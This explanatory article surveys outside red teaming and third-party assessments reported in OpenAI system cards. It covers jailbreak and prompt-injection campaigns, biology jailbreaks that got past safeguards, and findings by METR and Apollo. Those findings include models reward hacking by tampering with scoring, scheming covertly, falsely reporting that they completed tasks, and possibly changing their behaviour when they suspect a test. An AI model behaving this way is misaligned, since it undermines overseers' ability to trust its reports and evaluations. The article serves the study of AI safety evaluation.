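# External red teaming in OpenAI's system cards, from o1 onward

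## Who tests OpenAI's models from outside, and what is a system card?

A system card is a report that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes on the safety testing of one of its models, usually when it releases the model. OpenAI counts the cards towards its voluntary safety commitments. According to its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, OpenAI uses the cards to tell readers what shapes a system's behaviour: where it performs badly, what effects it may have on society, such as bias, and how it held up under deliberate attack.

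The 49-page *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), published in December 2024, has the usual layout. It starts with the training data and OpenAI's own tests for forbidden content, invented facts, bias and jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to give answers it was trained to refuse. The next four pages or so cover external red teaming, in which people outside the company try to find harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. Some 25 pages then cover the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for rating severe risks from its models and deciding which safeguards they need. Under the version in force at the time, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated "medium" or lower with its safeguards in place. Outsiders supplied evidence, but the Safety Advisory Group, a body within OpenAI, settled the rating.

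### What was new about o1

o1 is a reasoning model. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to work through a problem in text before it answers. That working text is the chain of thought, and ChatGPT users see only a summary of it.

A model that can work through OpenAI's safety rules before answering is harder to trick with familiar prompts. Testers would therefore have learned less from trying old jailbreaks on o1 than on GPT-4o, OpenAI's older non-reasoning model. On StrongReject, an academic collection of jailbreaks, OpenAI scored o1 at 0.72 and GPT-4o at 0.22, counting only the most effective tenth of attacks on each prompt.

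The chain of thought also let OpenAI compare a model's reasoning with its answer. OpenAI used GPT-4o to check 102,443 chains of thought from o1-preview, the version it had released that September, for signs of deception, and GPT-4o flagged 180. In 43 of those, o1-preview had made something up and its reasoning showed that it had, typically when a user asked for references it could not look up. This check requires the hidden chain of thought, which OpenAI did not give to Apollo Research, the outside group that tested o1 for deception.

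OpenAI also asked its outside testers to look at what a better reasoner might be able to do in cyberattacks, AI research and "deceptive alignment", where a model only appears to share its developers' aims. In *Early access for safety testing*, a call for researchers from the same month, OpenAI wrote that more capable models need new testing techniques. It gave several examples, including tests for scheming, Apollo's term for a model covertly pursuing goals its developers or users do not share.

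### The cards, in order

These are the main cards from o1 to GPT-5:

- 5 December 2024: o1. A separate card from September 2024 covers o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini.
- 31 January 2025: o3-mini, a small, fast reasoning model, in the *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* by OpenAI (2025).
- 25 February 2025: deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). It ran on an early version of o3, so outsiders were testing a relative of o3 weeks before o3 had a card of its own. OpenAI had already released the tool to its Pro subscribers.
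- 27 February 2025: GPT-4.5, in the *OpenAI GPT-4.5 System Card* by OpenAI (2025). This is not a reasoning model; the launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), describes it as working "without reasoning".
- 16 April 2025: o3 and o4-mini, in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* by OpenAI (2025). The copy on OpenAI's safety site carries a wrong date, 1 March 2024.
- 7 August 2025: GPT-5, which pairs a fast model with a reasoning model, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

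OpenAI can change a card after publishing it, as it did in April 2026 when it added a section on chains of thought to the GPT-5 card. It has also kept issuing new cards. Its *Deployment safety* page, which collects them, lists a GPT-6 Cyber card and several addenda to the GPT-6 cards.

Outside testers usually get a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in its training, which may differ from the version OpenAI releases. The red teamers for o1 worked on a series of checkpoints between October and early December 2024. The red teamers for o3-mini had a "near-final" checkpoint, and OpenAI judged that the risk recommendations it drew from their work still held for the finished model.

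### The Red Teaming Network

Before o1, OpenAI had used outside experts to test the image generator DALL·E 2 and GPT-4, recruiting them separately before each big release. In September 2023 it set up a standing pool instead, which it announced on the 19th (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts*, 2023). *OpenAI Red Teaming Network* (OpenAI, 2023), the announcement, gives the pool's rules.

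Anyone with relevant expertise could apply, from any country. OpenAI listed 26 fields of interest, including chemistry, cybersecurity, child safety, law, anthropology and linguistics. It wanted applicants with demonstrated expertise, no conflicts of interest and, ideally, more than one language, and it gave weight to geographic spread and under-represented groups. Applicants did not need technical ability or earlier work with AI. Applications closed on 1 December 2023, though OpenAI said they might reopen.

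OpenAI picks members for each project according to what the project needs, so not every member tests every model. It told applicants that the commitment could be as little as five to ten hours a year. It pays members for their project work but published no rates. The work falls under a non-disclosure agreement, and a project may stay confidential indefinitely. Members can still publish their other research.

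Under those last two rules, a network member who finds something alarming in an unreleased model generally cannot write about it publicly. The public hears of it if OpenAI chooses to report it. OpenAI told applicants that it had published many such findings in its system cards and blog posts. It described the network as a complement to outside governance practices such as third-party audits.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed that April under an international reporting scheme, describes the network in the present tense. It is too old to show whether the network is still running in 2026.

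The cards give little information on this point. The o1 card names the network and explains what its members did. The red-teaming passages of later cards refer more generally to "red teamers" (o3-mini), "groups of external red teamers" (deep research), "external red teamers" (o3 and o4-mini) and more than 400 "external testers and experts" (GPT-5). The o3-mini card cites the network's web page only in its bibliography. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI reused test sets from earlier red teaming and ran no new human campaign.

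The acknowledgements suggest that OpenAI kept using the network at least into early 2025, even though it had stopped using the name. OpenAI thanks 45 individual red teamers in the o1 card, 31 in the o3-mini card and 33 in the deep research card. Ten people appear in all three lists, allowing for small differences in spelling. That looks like a standing pool, although OpenAI does not mark who in these lists belongs to the network.

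### Four kinds of outsider

The individual experts are the largest group. The o1 list includes Shelby Grossman, Mario Krenn and Per Carlbring, but OpenAI prints only names, without employers or fields, so readers cannot tell from the card which subjects the experts covered. For o1, network members mostly did pairwise comparisons, in which they chatted with two unnamed models side by side and judged which one answered more safely. Later versions of the test used more than two models. OpenAI adds that taking part does not mean endorsing its release plans.

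Red-teaming companies attack models as a business. Gray Swan AI is the one that appears repeatedly in OpenAI's system cards. It runs an online arena where people compete to jailbreak models. This produces an attack success rate, the share of attempted jailbreaks that produce a harmful answer under a stated grading rule. OpenAI also thanks Faculty, Haize Labs and Virtue AI in the o1 card, but doesn't describe their work in its red-teaming section. The deep research acknowledgements include a firm called Lysios LLC. Microsoft's in-house AI Red Team tested GPT-5, so the testers are not all small specialist firms.

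Third-party assessors are outside organisations that use their own methods to test a model's capabilities or behaviour. METR is a research nonprofit that studies whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Apollo Research looks for scheming. Pattern Labs, a security firm, joined them for o3 and o4-mini and tested the models' hacking skill.

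Assessors differ from red teamers mainly in who does the analysis. Network members give their ratings and conversations to OpenAI, which analyses them. METR and Apollo drew their own conclusions about o1 and published their own reports, which OpenAI summarised and linked to. Readers can check OpenAI's summaries against those reports, but nobody outside OpenAI can check its analysis against the network's raw ratings. However, OpenAI reviews assessors' publications before they appear.

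The fourth kind of outside tester is a government body, and OpenAI has used two, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes. In August 2024 it announced an agreement with the US institute that also involved the UK one, and both tested o1 before release. OpenAI mentions those tests in one sentence of the o1 system card and notes that the results are "not included in this report". In April 2025 it gave slightly more detail, saying that the US institute had tested o3 and o4-mini for cyber and biological capabilities, while the UK institute had covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards. The institutes are now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US and the AI Security Institute in the UK.

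### How OpenAI's labels moved

OpenAI has changed how it sorts these groups over time. The o1 card puts the network's comparisons, Gray Swan's arena, Apollo and METR under a single heading, "External Red Teaming". It defines red teaming broadly enough to cover all four, as experts carrying out "open-ended discovery for possible risks".

By the GPT-4.5 card, Apollo and METR had their own headings next to the red-teaming section, no longer inside it. In its filing of 15 April 2025, OpenAI used the phrase "third party assessors" for METR, Apollo and the two government institutes together. The o3 and o4-mini card, published the next day, has a section called "Third Party Assessments", which covers METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs and opens with a note on the institutes' work. OpenAI used much the same grouping that July in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit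 concerned with risks from AI. The GPT-5 card has a section called "Red Teaming & External Assessments", but OpenAI describes only red teaming there: campaigns on attack planning and prompt injections, and the Microsoft team's exercise. The campaigns on biological risks come later, in the part of the card on safeguards.

The fullest attempt at a scheme is OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), a post from November of that year. OpenAI divides third-party assessment into three forms:

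- independent evaluations, in which an outside team applies its own methods, as METR does;
- methodology reviews, in which outsiders check OpenAI's tests instead of running their own;
- expert probing, in which specialists try out a model on realistic tasks from their own field and fill in a survey about how much it helped.

In this post, OpenAI explicitly separates assessment from red teaming only for expert probing, which it says differs because red teaming sets out to stress-test particular safeguards. For other assessments, a list near the end implies the separation by placing "structured red teaming efforts" and work with CAISI and the UK institute among the "other mechanisms" that run alongside third-party assessments. So the government institutes, which counted as third-party assessors in April, were outside the category by November.

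OpenAI had narrowed its idea of red teaming from open-ended discovery to attacks on safeguards, so most of what METR and Apollo did for o1 would no longer qualify. The labels had also come to describe an activity more than a type of person. A biologist who tries to break GPT-5's safeguards is a red teamer, but the same biologist is taking part in a third-party assessment when scoring how much a version without refusals would help a novice. Comparing the amount of "external red teaming" in the o1 card with the amount in a later one therefore requires checking whose work each card counts.

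## What did the outside red teamers do, and what did they find?

Red teamers mainly attacked the models, so that OpenAI could measure how often attacks produced harmful answers, and compared models side by side to judge which was safer. In most comparisons, they preferred the newer reasoning model. In every attack campaign, some attacks succeeded.

### o1-preview: scientists, security experts and automated attacks

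The red teamers for o1-preview and o1-mini had access from early August to mid-September 2024 and tested versions at different stages of training. Some wrote jailbreaks by hand. OpenAI later reran those prompts on a newer o1-preview and on GPT-4o, and o1-preview did better in most categories. The testers had not written the prompts to beat GPT-4o, so the result is fairly convincing, unless OpenAI had meanwhile trained o1-preview on them, which it doesn't mention doing.

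Partner organisations also attacked the models with automated tools, starting from requests that the models had refused. o1-preview resisted these attacks 44% of the time and o1-mini 15%. OpenAI concluded that resistance to jailbreaks "remains a challenge", though it took the gap between the two models as a sign that stronger models can be made harder to break. It gives no figure for GPT-4o here, so we can't tell from this test whether o1-preview was an improvement on it.

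For attack planning, OpenAI worked with international security experts to build a set of human-written prompts and judge whether any answer would help a lone attacker, a group or a state. On the prompts the experts rated most severe, o1-preview and o1-mini either refused or answered too poorly to be useful. OpenAI doesn't separate the refusals from the poor answers, which matters because a more capable model might answer better.

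The natural scientists weren't trying to break anything. They gave the model ordinary scientific tasks and reported what they saw:

- In biology, it was much better than existing models at proposing and explaining laboratory procedures, in enough detail for a novice.
- In chemistry, its procedures looked plausible but left out toxic by-products, explosion hazards and, in some cases, the fact that a solvent would melt the glassware.
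- It was inconsistent in refusing requests about nerve agents. OpenAI did not count this as a significant risk because the model could not plan a synthesis.
- In a couple of cases it correctly answered dual-use questions, which have both peaceful and harmful applications, where GPT-4o had failed.

Red teamers also found o1-preview more convincing than GPT-4o in some fields because it went into more detail. OpenAI worried that this would make people more likely to believe facts the model had made up. The detail in o1's answers was also a problem.

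### o1: which of two answers is safer?

Testers in the Red Teaming Network compared o1 with GPT-4o on topics they chose themselves. They marked one model as less safe, both as equally safe, or the result as unknown. OpenAI counted only conversations in which the tester had seen at least one unsafe answer. Testers rated o1 safer in 59.75% of these and GPT-4o safer in 28.48%, and 11.76% were ties.

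The 60% covers only conversations in which at least one model answered unsafely, so it does not measure how often o1 behaves safely. If testers hold 1,000 conversations and both models answer safely in 900 of them, OpenAI drops those 900, and the 60% describes the other 100. Even in those 100, o1 could win with an unsafe answer if GPT-4o's was worse. A pairwise result shows which model a particular group of testers preferred, on prompts they had designed to cause trouble. It also helps OpenAI find the conversations in which the new model did worse than the old one.

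OpenAI reviewed the conversations that o1 had lost and found four common reasons. o1 gave more detail, which testers marked down when the request was for dangerous or illicit advice. It also engaged more with risky plans, so people might rely on it too much. When a tester asked about ways to attach a rope for rock climbing, for instance, GPT-4o tended to give a generic answer, while o1 engaged with the question. Some of o1's refusals were terse and lacked the explanations and resources that GPT-4o offered. Finally, OpenAI's own policies sometimes kept o1 from answering well. On health questions, it could be reluctant to attribute traits to people even when those traits were relevant.

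Terse refusals and excessive caution about health don't help an attacker, so "less safe" covered unhelpful answers as well as dangerous ones. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the 28.48% each kind made up.

The results were less favorable to o1 in Gray Swan's arena, where participants tried to get violent content, self-harm content and malicious code out of it. For violence and self-harm, an attempt counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation software scored the answer at 0.8 or above; Gray Swan's own classifiers judged the code. OpenAI reports attack success rates of 6% for harmful text, 5% for prompts that combined images and text, and 5% for malicious code, compared with about 3.5%, 4% and 6% for GPT-4o. OpenAI again attributed o1's slightly worse results on violence and self-harm to detail, saying that once a jailbreak had worked, o1 wrote longer and more specific answers, and more of them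 were severe enough to count.

### o3-mini: does it matter who judges?

For o3-mini, testers saw answers from GPT-4o, o1 and a near-final o3-mini without being told which model was which. All three models could browse the web and run code. Bioterrorism (14.2% of conversations) and hacking (13.8%) were the most common of the subjects OpenAI lists. The testers then rated their own conversations, which were also rated by other red teamers and an outside data-labelling company.

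| Match-up | Testers themselves | Peers | Labelling company |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini safer than GPT-4o | 73.3% ± 4.0 | 83.1% ± 1.4 | 82.4% ± 2.0 |
| o1 safer than GPT-4o | 71.8% ± 2.8 | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 82.4% ± 2.1 |
| o3-mini safer than o1 | 51.9% ± 3.8 | 50.4% ± 0.6 | 49.9% ± 2.6 |

OpenAI calculated these percentages with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning many comparisons into a single ranking, rather than reporting raw counts. The method gives each AI model a strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The rows therefore depend on one another. For example, by the testers' own ratings, the odds of beating GPT-4o are about 2.75 to 1 for o3-mini and 2.55 to 1 for o1. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of 1.08 to 1 for o3-mini against o1, which is the 51.9% in the table.

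All three groups rated o1 and o3-mini about equal and well ahead of GPT-4o. But the people who had written the conversations favoured the newer models by about ten points less than the other raters did. OpenAI doesn't explain the gap. Perhaps the writers, who knew what they were after, noticed harmful content that others missed. The other raters may also have relied more on whether a model had refused. GPT-4o refused 34.2% of the queries, o3-mini 56% and o1 63.5%, which OpenAI takes as support for the ranking. It also notes that not every query deserved a refusal, which means a model could do well on this test partly by refusing too much.

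The table also provides a rough check on the December result. Excluding ties, o1 beat GPT-4o in 68% of conversations in December and in 72% with the new testers, who used different prompts and tools.

The arena results are much less stable. Gray Swan made the near-final o3-mini available there on 4 January 2025, and OpenAI reports average attack success rates per user of 3.6% for o3-mini, 3.7% for o1-mini, 4.0% for GPT-4o and 1.9% for o1. o1's rate was less than half of GPT-4o's, although about a month earlier it had done slightly worse than GPT-4o on violence and self-harm. Most of that change is probably due to changes in the test. The subjects now included illicit advice, extremism and political persuasion, and an answer had to pass a second classifier as well as trigger the moderation software. Arena rates from different cards are therefore not directly comparable.

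### Deep research and GPT-4.5: reusing the red teamers' prompts

OpenAI asked deep research's red teamers to look at privacy and at malicious instructions on web pages, as well as the usual forbidden content. They got past some of the model's refusals. One red teamer used the tool to find the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. OpenAI updated some of its safety policies and trained the model further to refuse such requests.

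A separate campaign covered risky advice, such as help with planning an attack. Testers ranked deep research as safer than GPT-4o in 59.2% of comparisons and safer than o3-mini in 45.4% (both ±3.9 points). They ranked o3-mini as safer than GPT-4o in 63.5%. OpenAI then turned the testers' conversations into an automated test, where deep research did better than o3-mini. Deep research avoided unsafe output in 67% of cases, o3-mini in 61%, o1 in 68% and GPT-4o in 40%. OpenAI doesn't comment on the reversal. The two methods can disagree because the testers ranked answers against each other by their own standards, while OpenAI's automated tests generally check each answer against its policies.

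OpenAI reused tests like this one for GPT-4.5 in place of a new campaign, though it still introduces the results as those of "our external red teaming campaign". OpenAI gave as its reason that recent campaigns had produced tests that no model had yet mastered, and that these gave an overview of the current risks. It used two sets of prompts:

- On jailbreaks from the o3-mini campaign, GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe output 51% of the time, against 50% for GPT-4o, 63% for o1 and 26% for o3-mini.
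- On the risky-advice prompts from the deep research campaign, it scored 46%, against 40% for GPT-4o, 61% for o3-mini, 67% for deep research and 68% for o1.

OpenAI is right that these tests were still hard enough to be informative, but they are less useful as a substitute for human testers. o3-mini's 26% is so low because testers developed the first set against o3-mini, adjusting to its responses. Nobody did this with GPT-4.5, so its 51% may make it look better than it is. Old prompts are also unlikely to reveal a weakness that earlier models didn't have.

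### o3 and o4-mini: images only

The pairwise comparison for o3 and o4-mini covered only conversations with images. Testers saw answers from GPT-4o, o1 and near-final versions of the two new models, looked for cases where at least one answer seemed unsafe, and then picked the least safe one. OpenAI converted their successive choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess that estimates each player's strength from wins and losses. It published the scores in a chart and described only their order in the text. Testers tended to see o3 and o4-mini as safer than o1, and all the reasoning models as safer than GPT-4o. OpenAI supplied several checkpoints of each new model during the campaign and pooled them, so the scores don't describe any single version of o3.

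### GPT-5: attack planning

GPT-5's outside testing was much larger. OpenAI says more than 400 testers spent over 5,000 hours on it, or about 12 hours each. The campaigns focused on GPT-5's reasoning model. Some ran on an internal platform before release, while others tested the safeguards in ChatGPT or in the API, which developers use to access OpenAI's models. OpenAI gives the length of several campaigns but not their dates.

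To test GPT-5 on violent attack planning, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security. They compared it with o3 on subjects such as weapons and the security of sensitive sites, without knowing which model was which. They rated answers throughout each conversation, and OpenAI adjusted the totals so that long conversations and the most active testers didn't dominate. GPT-5 came out as safer 65.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 63.7% to 66.5%). OpenAI attributes this to differences in how much detail the models gave and to "safe completions", a method that trains the model to keep its answers within safe limits instead of choosing between full help and refusal.

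OpenAI also prints an effect size for this result, Cohen's h, which measures the distance between two proportions:

h = 2·arcsin(√p1) − 2·arcsin(√p2)

For GPT-5, p1 is 0.651 and p2 is 0.349. The two terms are 1.878 and 1.264, and their difference is 0.61, which matches the printed figure. OpenAI calls this large, though by the usual rule of thumb 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The effect sizes printed for o1 and GPT-5 are probably not comparable. The o1 card gives an h of 0.319 for o1's lead over GPT-4o, about half the h for GPT-5's lead over o3. But putting o1's 59.75% and 28.48% into the formula used for GPT-5 gives 1.767 − 1.126, or about 0.64, which is close to GPT-5's 0.61. OpenAI doesn't show its working, but it may have given o1 half of the ties, which takes it to 65.63%, and compared that with 50%. That calculation gives 0.318, very close to the printed number.

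### GPT-5: prompt injections, Microsoft's review and biology

A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Two outside groups spent two weeks looking for ways to use such instructions against ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to other services. They reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable. OpenAI changed its safeguards before release and planned further work on other risks. Gray Swan separately ran a prompt injection benchmark, on which GPT-5 got the best results to date.

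OpenAI had been more guarded three weeks earlier in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers a tool that can operate a web browser for its user. The card says that several cybersecurity organisations tested for prompt injections, but it withholds the details so as not to help attackers. It does give scores on tests that drew on red teaming. ChatGPT agent ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages 95% of the time, compared with 89% for the o3 version of Operator, an earlier browsing agent. But it resisted attacks that tried to make it fetch and leak private data only 67% of the time, compared with 75% for Operator. OpenAI notes that these scores don't account for the product's other defences.

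Microsoft's AI Red Team spent several weeks testing GPT-5, using more than 70 of its own experts and software that ran almost a million hostile conversations. The team tested for 18 kinds of harm, from malware to emotional dependence. According to OpenAI, it found GPT-5 at least as safe as o3 in most of the critical categories. Attacks over several turns sometimes worked, but they took a lot of effort and usually produced only moderately harmful answers. The clearest weakness was in recognising and responding to some people in mental or emotional distress, which OpenAI had also found in its own tests. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so it is only partly an outsider.

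The biology campaigns tested more directly whether the safeguards would hold. In a pairwise comparison, testers who had or were working towards PhDs rated GPT-5 safer than o3 60.0% of the time, with a wide interval of 53.2% to 66.9%. Other testers tried to get as much information as possible from each model on ten sets of questions about biological weapons, and o3 often provided slightly more.

OpenAI also hired 19 people with biology PhDs to attack GPT-5 through the API for ten days. They reported 46 potential jailbreaks in about 380 hours of work. Most of the reports contained some forbidden content, but OpenAI judged that only three had specific information of practical use for a weapon. It says its monitor, a second model that checks answers before users see them, would have blocked all three.

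In Gray Swan's arena, 277 of 28,367 attempts (0.98%) on the same ten sets of questions succeeded. OpenAI reviewed 60 of the successful attempts and found that the monitor would have stopped 58; it considered the other two grading errors. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, spent 80 hours on the system and found several partial weaknesses, as well as a possible way past the monitor that made the answers much worse. The UK AI Security Institute, which had inside information about the safeguards, found one jailbreak that evaded every layer. OpenAI was still patching it when it published the card.

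In these tests, skilled people could get forbidden biological content out of GPT-5 itself. OpenAI was relying on the monitor and account bans to stop them from using it.

### GPT-5.4: no new campaign

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes no new campaign by human red teamers, although outside assessors, including Apollo, tested the model. As with GPT-4.5, OpenAI used an automated test based on earlier red teaming. This test replaced StrongReject, the academic jailbreak collection, and is harder because the attacker adapts over a whole conversation. GPT-5.4 did a little better on it than GPT-5.2, and both did much better than GPT-5.1. OpenAI doesn't say whether the people behind the original red-teaming exercises were outsiders. This card alone also doesn't show that OpenAI has given up human campaigns, because it has since published cards for GPT-6.

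## What did METR, Apollo Research and other assessors find?

Between 2024 and 2026, outside assessors measured large gains in OpenAI's models' ability to do software work and hacking on their own. Neither METR nor Apollo concluded that any of these models was likely to cause a catastrophe. But their tests became harder to interpret, because newer models often cheated on the tasks or showed signs of suspecting they were being tested.

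### METR: how long a task can a model finish?

METR gives a model multi-step tasks, mostly software work, to attempt on its own using a virtual computer. A language model only produces text, so METR runs it inside a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. A poor scaffold can make a capable model perform badly.

METR's main measure since early 2025 has been the time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR calculates it by fitting a curve in which the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. A model with a 90-minute horizon is therefore expected to fail about half of 90-minute tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running list of results, now uses a larger set of tasks than the first version did in March 2025.

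The earliest tests were rushed. According to OpenAI, METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August 2024, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and tested them until 9 September. In a basic scaffold, both models struggled to use tools. They did better when METR had them advise other models, roughly matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best public model. METR couldn't confidently set an upper bound on their abilities, because a little work on the scaffold had raised the scores a lot and few of the remaining failures looked like real limits.

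METR had the same problem with o1 in December. In a scaffold that let o1 choose among six options at each step, it scored about as well as people who had two hours for each attempt. METR called this a poor upper bound, and OpenAI lists its reasons:

- Scores had risen significantly as METR adapted the scaffold, so more work might have raised them further.
- About 70% of the failures that remained were probably spurious. In some of them, for example, o1 had used the tools wrongly.
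- METR didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training o1.
- o1 solved a reasoning task on which METR had never seen a public model succeed.

The o1 result therefore shows what METR managed to get out of the model, and o1 may have been capable of more. METR compared o1's score on the whole set of tasks with the score of people working to a time limit, so the result also isn't a two-hour time horizon.

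METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and OpenAI also shared some of its internal test results. For o3 and o4-mini METR had 15 days, again with earlier checkpoints, and OpenAI reports that both models did better than other public models and than METR's own projections. For GPT-5 it had three weeks. These are its estimates since then, with a range where one is available:

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
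|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 30 minutes |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | about 1 hour 15 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1 hour 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 15 minutes (1h05 to 4h30) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes (1h15 to 5h50) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | about 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 11.3 hours (5 to 40 hours) |

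METR changed its tasks more than once over this period, so the table shows the direction of travel better than the exact pace.

### Cheating and the time horizon

The last two estimates depend heavily on how METR treats reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test without doing the task. METR detected o3 attempting this in about 1% of runs. On one task from METR's AI research set, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. METR gave those 5 runs a score of zero.

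METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking. When METR stopped counting those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same type of scaffold. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways:

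- If cheating counts as failure, METR's usual rule, the estimate is 11.3 hours.
- If METR discards the runs with cheating, it is 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours, well beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

The range in the second case is so wide because discarding those runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The 11.3 hours produced by the usual rule could also be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

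METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends less on METR's own measurement than METR's earlier conclusions did.

METR had already started to rely on information from OpenAI when it assessed GPT-5. It judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to sabotage AI development or mislead researchers about its abilities, or to survive and copy itself without human help. OpenAI had supplied all the key background METR asked for, including an assurance that it had not directly trained GPT-5 to hide its reasoning. METR said this information made it much more confident than it had been in earlier pre-release tests.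 In November 2025, METR built on that work and described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a "low-risk incremental improvement".

METR also thinks that testing a finished model comes too late for some risks. If it had found that GPT-5 posed one of these risks, the best time to act would have passed, because OpenAI staff could already use the model internally and someone could have stolen it.

### Apollo Research: will a model deceive when it has a reason to?

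Apollo gives a model a goal in an artificial situation where that goal conflicts with what its developers or users want. The model can drop the goal, pursue it openly or pursue it covertly, and only covert pursuit counts as scheming. Because the goal usually comes from Apollo's instructions, these tests show whether the model can scheme and whether it will when pushed, but much less about whether training has given it hidden goals of its own.

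Apollo's main conclusions from the first cards were:

- **o1** could do basic scheming and did so in the tests. Apollo thought it unlikely that this would lead to catastrophe, because o1 wasn't capable enough when acting on its own, but the tests weren't designed to settle that question.
- **GPT-4.5** scored between GPT-4o and o1, so Apollo judged its scheming risk to be lower than o1's.
- **o3 and o4-mini** scored lower than o1 but still sometimes deceived developers and users, including in tasks that resembled ordinary work. Apollo thought catastrophic harm unlikely. It considered smaller harms possible, such as a model misleading a user about a mistake that leaves faulty code.

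Apollo usually gave the models strong instructions to pursue a goal, and the results depend heavily on how strong those instructions were. On one measure of covert behaviour, o1's rate was 19% when Apollo told it to pursue its goal strongly and 6% when Apollo only gave it the goal. In one of the GPT-5 tests, the rate was 20.7% with a strongly worded goal and 3.4% with a weaker one. None of these figures is an estimate of how often the models deceive people in ordinary use.

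Apollo ran 26 evaluations of GPT-5 with more than 4,600 samples. GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of the samples and o3 in about 8%. The rate was 28% for a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained to comply even with unsafe requests.

OpenAI separately monitored conversations representative of real use, and its monitor flagged deception in about 2.1% of GPT-5's responses and 4.8% of o3's. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, although they look similar, because OpenAI's monitor also counted fairly minor cases and its conversations were not designed to provoke deception. Comparing the models is more useful, and GPT-5's rate was roughly half of o3's under both methods.

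### What if the model suspects a test?

A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested might behave differently outside tests. Apollo found that GPT-5 often reasoned about what a grader wanted, and that it showed less awareness of being tested in the runs where it acted covertly. This correlation suggests, but doesn't prove, that GPT-5 partly adjusted its behaviour to whether it thought it was being tested.

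The problem was clearer with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Apollo tests for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, by giving a model a reason to score low. On one such test, GPT-5.5 had an incentive to score below 50% but got 99.6% of the answers right. According to OpenAI, it was the first OpenAI model that didn't sandbag on any of Apollo's sandbagging tests. But 52% of the samples showed moderate or stronger signs that GPT-5.5 suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none when Apollo removed the incentive. The high score is therefore weaker evidence that the model wouldn't sandbag when it doesn't suspect a test.

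The 52% applies only to that set of samples. Across all of Apollo's tests, the figure was 22.1%, up from 17.3% for a pre-release GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for a pre-release GPT-5.3-Codex. Suspecting a test didn't always lead to good behaviour. GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Overall, Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the earlier models.

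Apollo reached much the same overall conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol in July, according to its *Scheming research* page. The AI newsletter Transformer reported in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* that the model mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 did that it was being tested. In a passage quoted by Forkast, Apollo warned that the model might be less aware of tests or that its awareness might be less visible.

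Forkast favours the second explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how it would be graded more often than GPT-5.5 did at the same reasoning effort. Evaluators can only count such reasoning when the model writes it down, so this doesn't show concealment, but it does show that a model that mentions a test less often need not be less focused on passing it. In separate research from July 2026, Apollo Research found that the kind of reinforcement learning companies use on their models increases reward-seeking, which is another reason to be cautious about treating falling rates of misbehaviour as real improvement.

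### Pattern Labs, now Irregular: how well can a model hack?

Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, tests models with hacking challenges in which they must find a hidden piece of text. The challenges cover avoiding detection, attacking networks, and finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI reports that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, while o4-mini solved 14 easy, 9 medium and none of the hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. The model sometimes mistook a small setback for a serious failure and abandoned a strategy that was working.

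GPT-5 did slightly better, solving 17 of 18 easy challenges and 8 of 14 medium ones, but again none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs came to the same conclusion about how much it would help an attacker.

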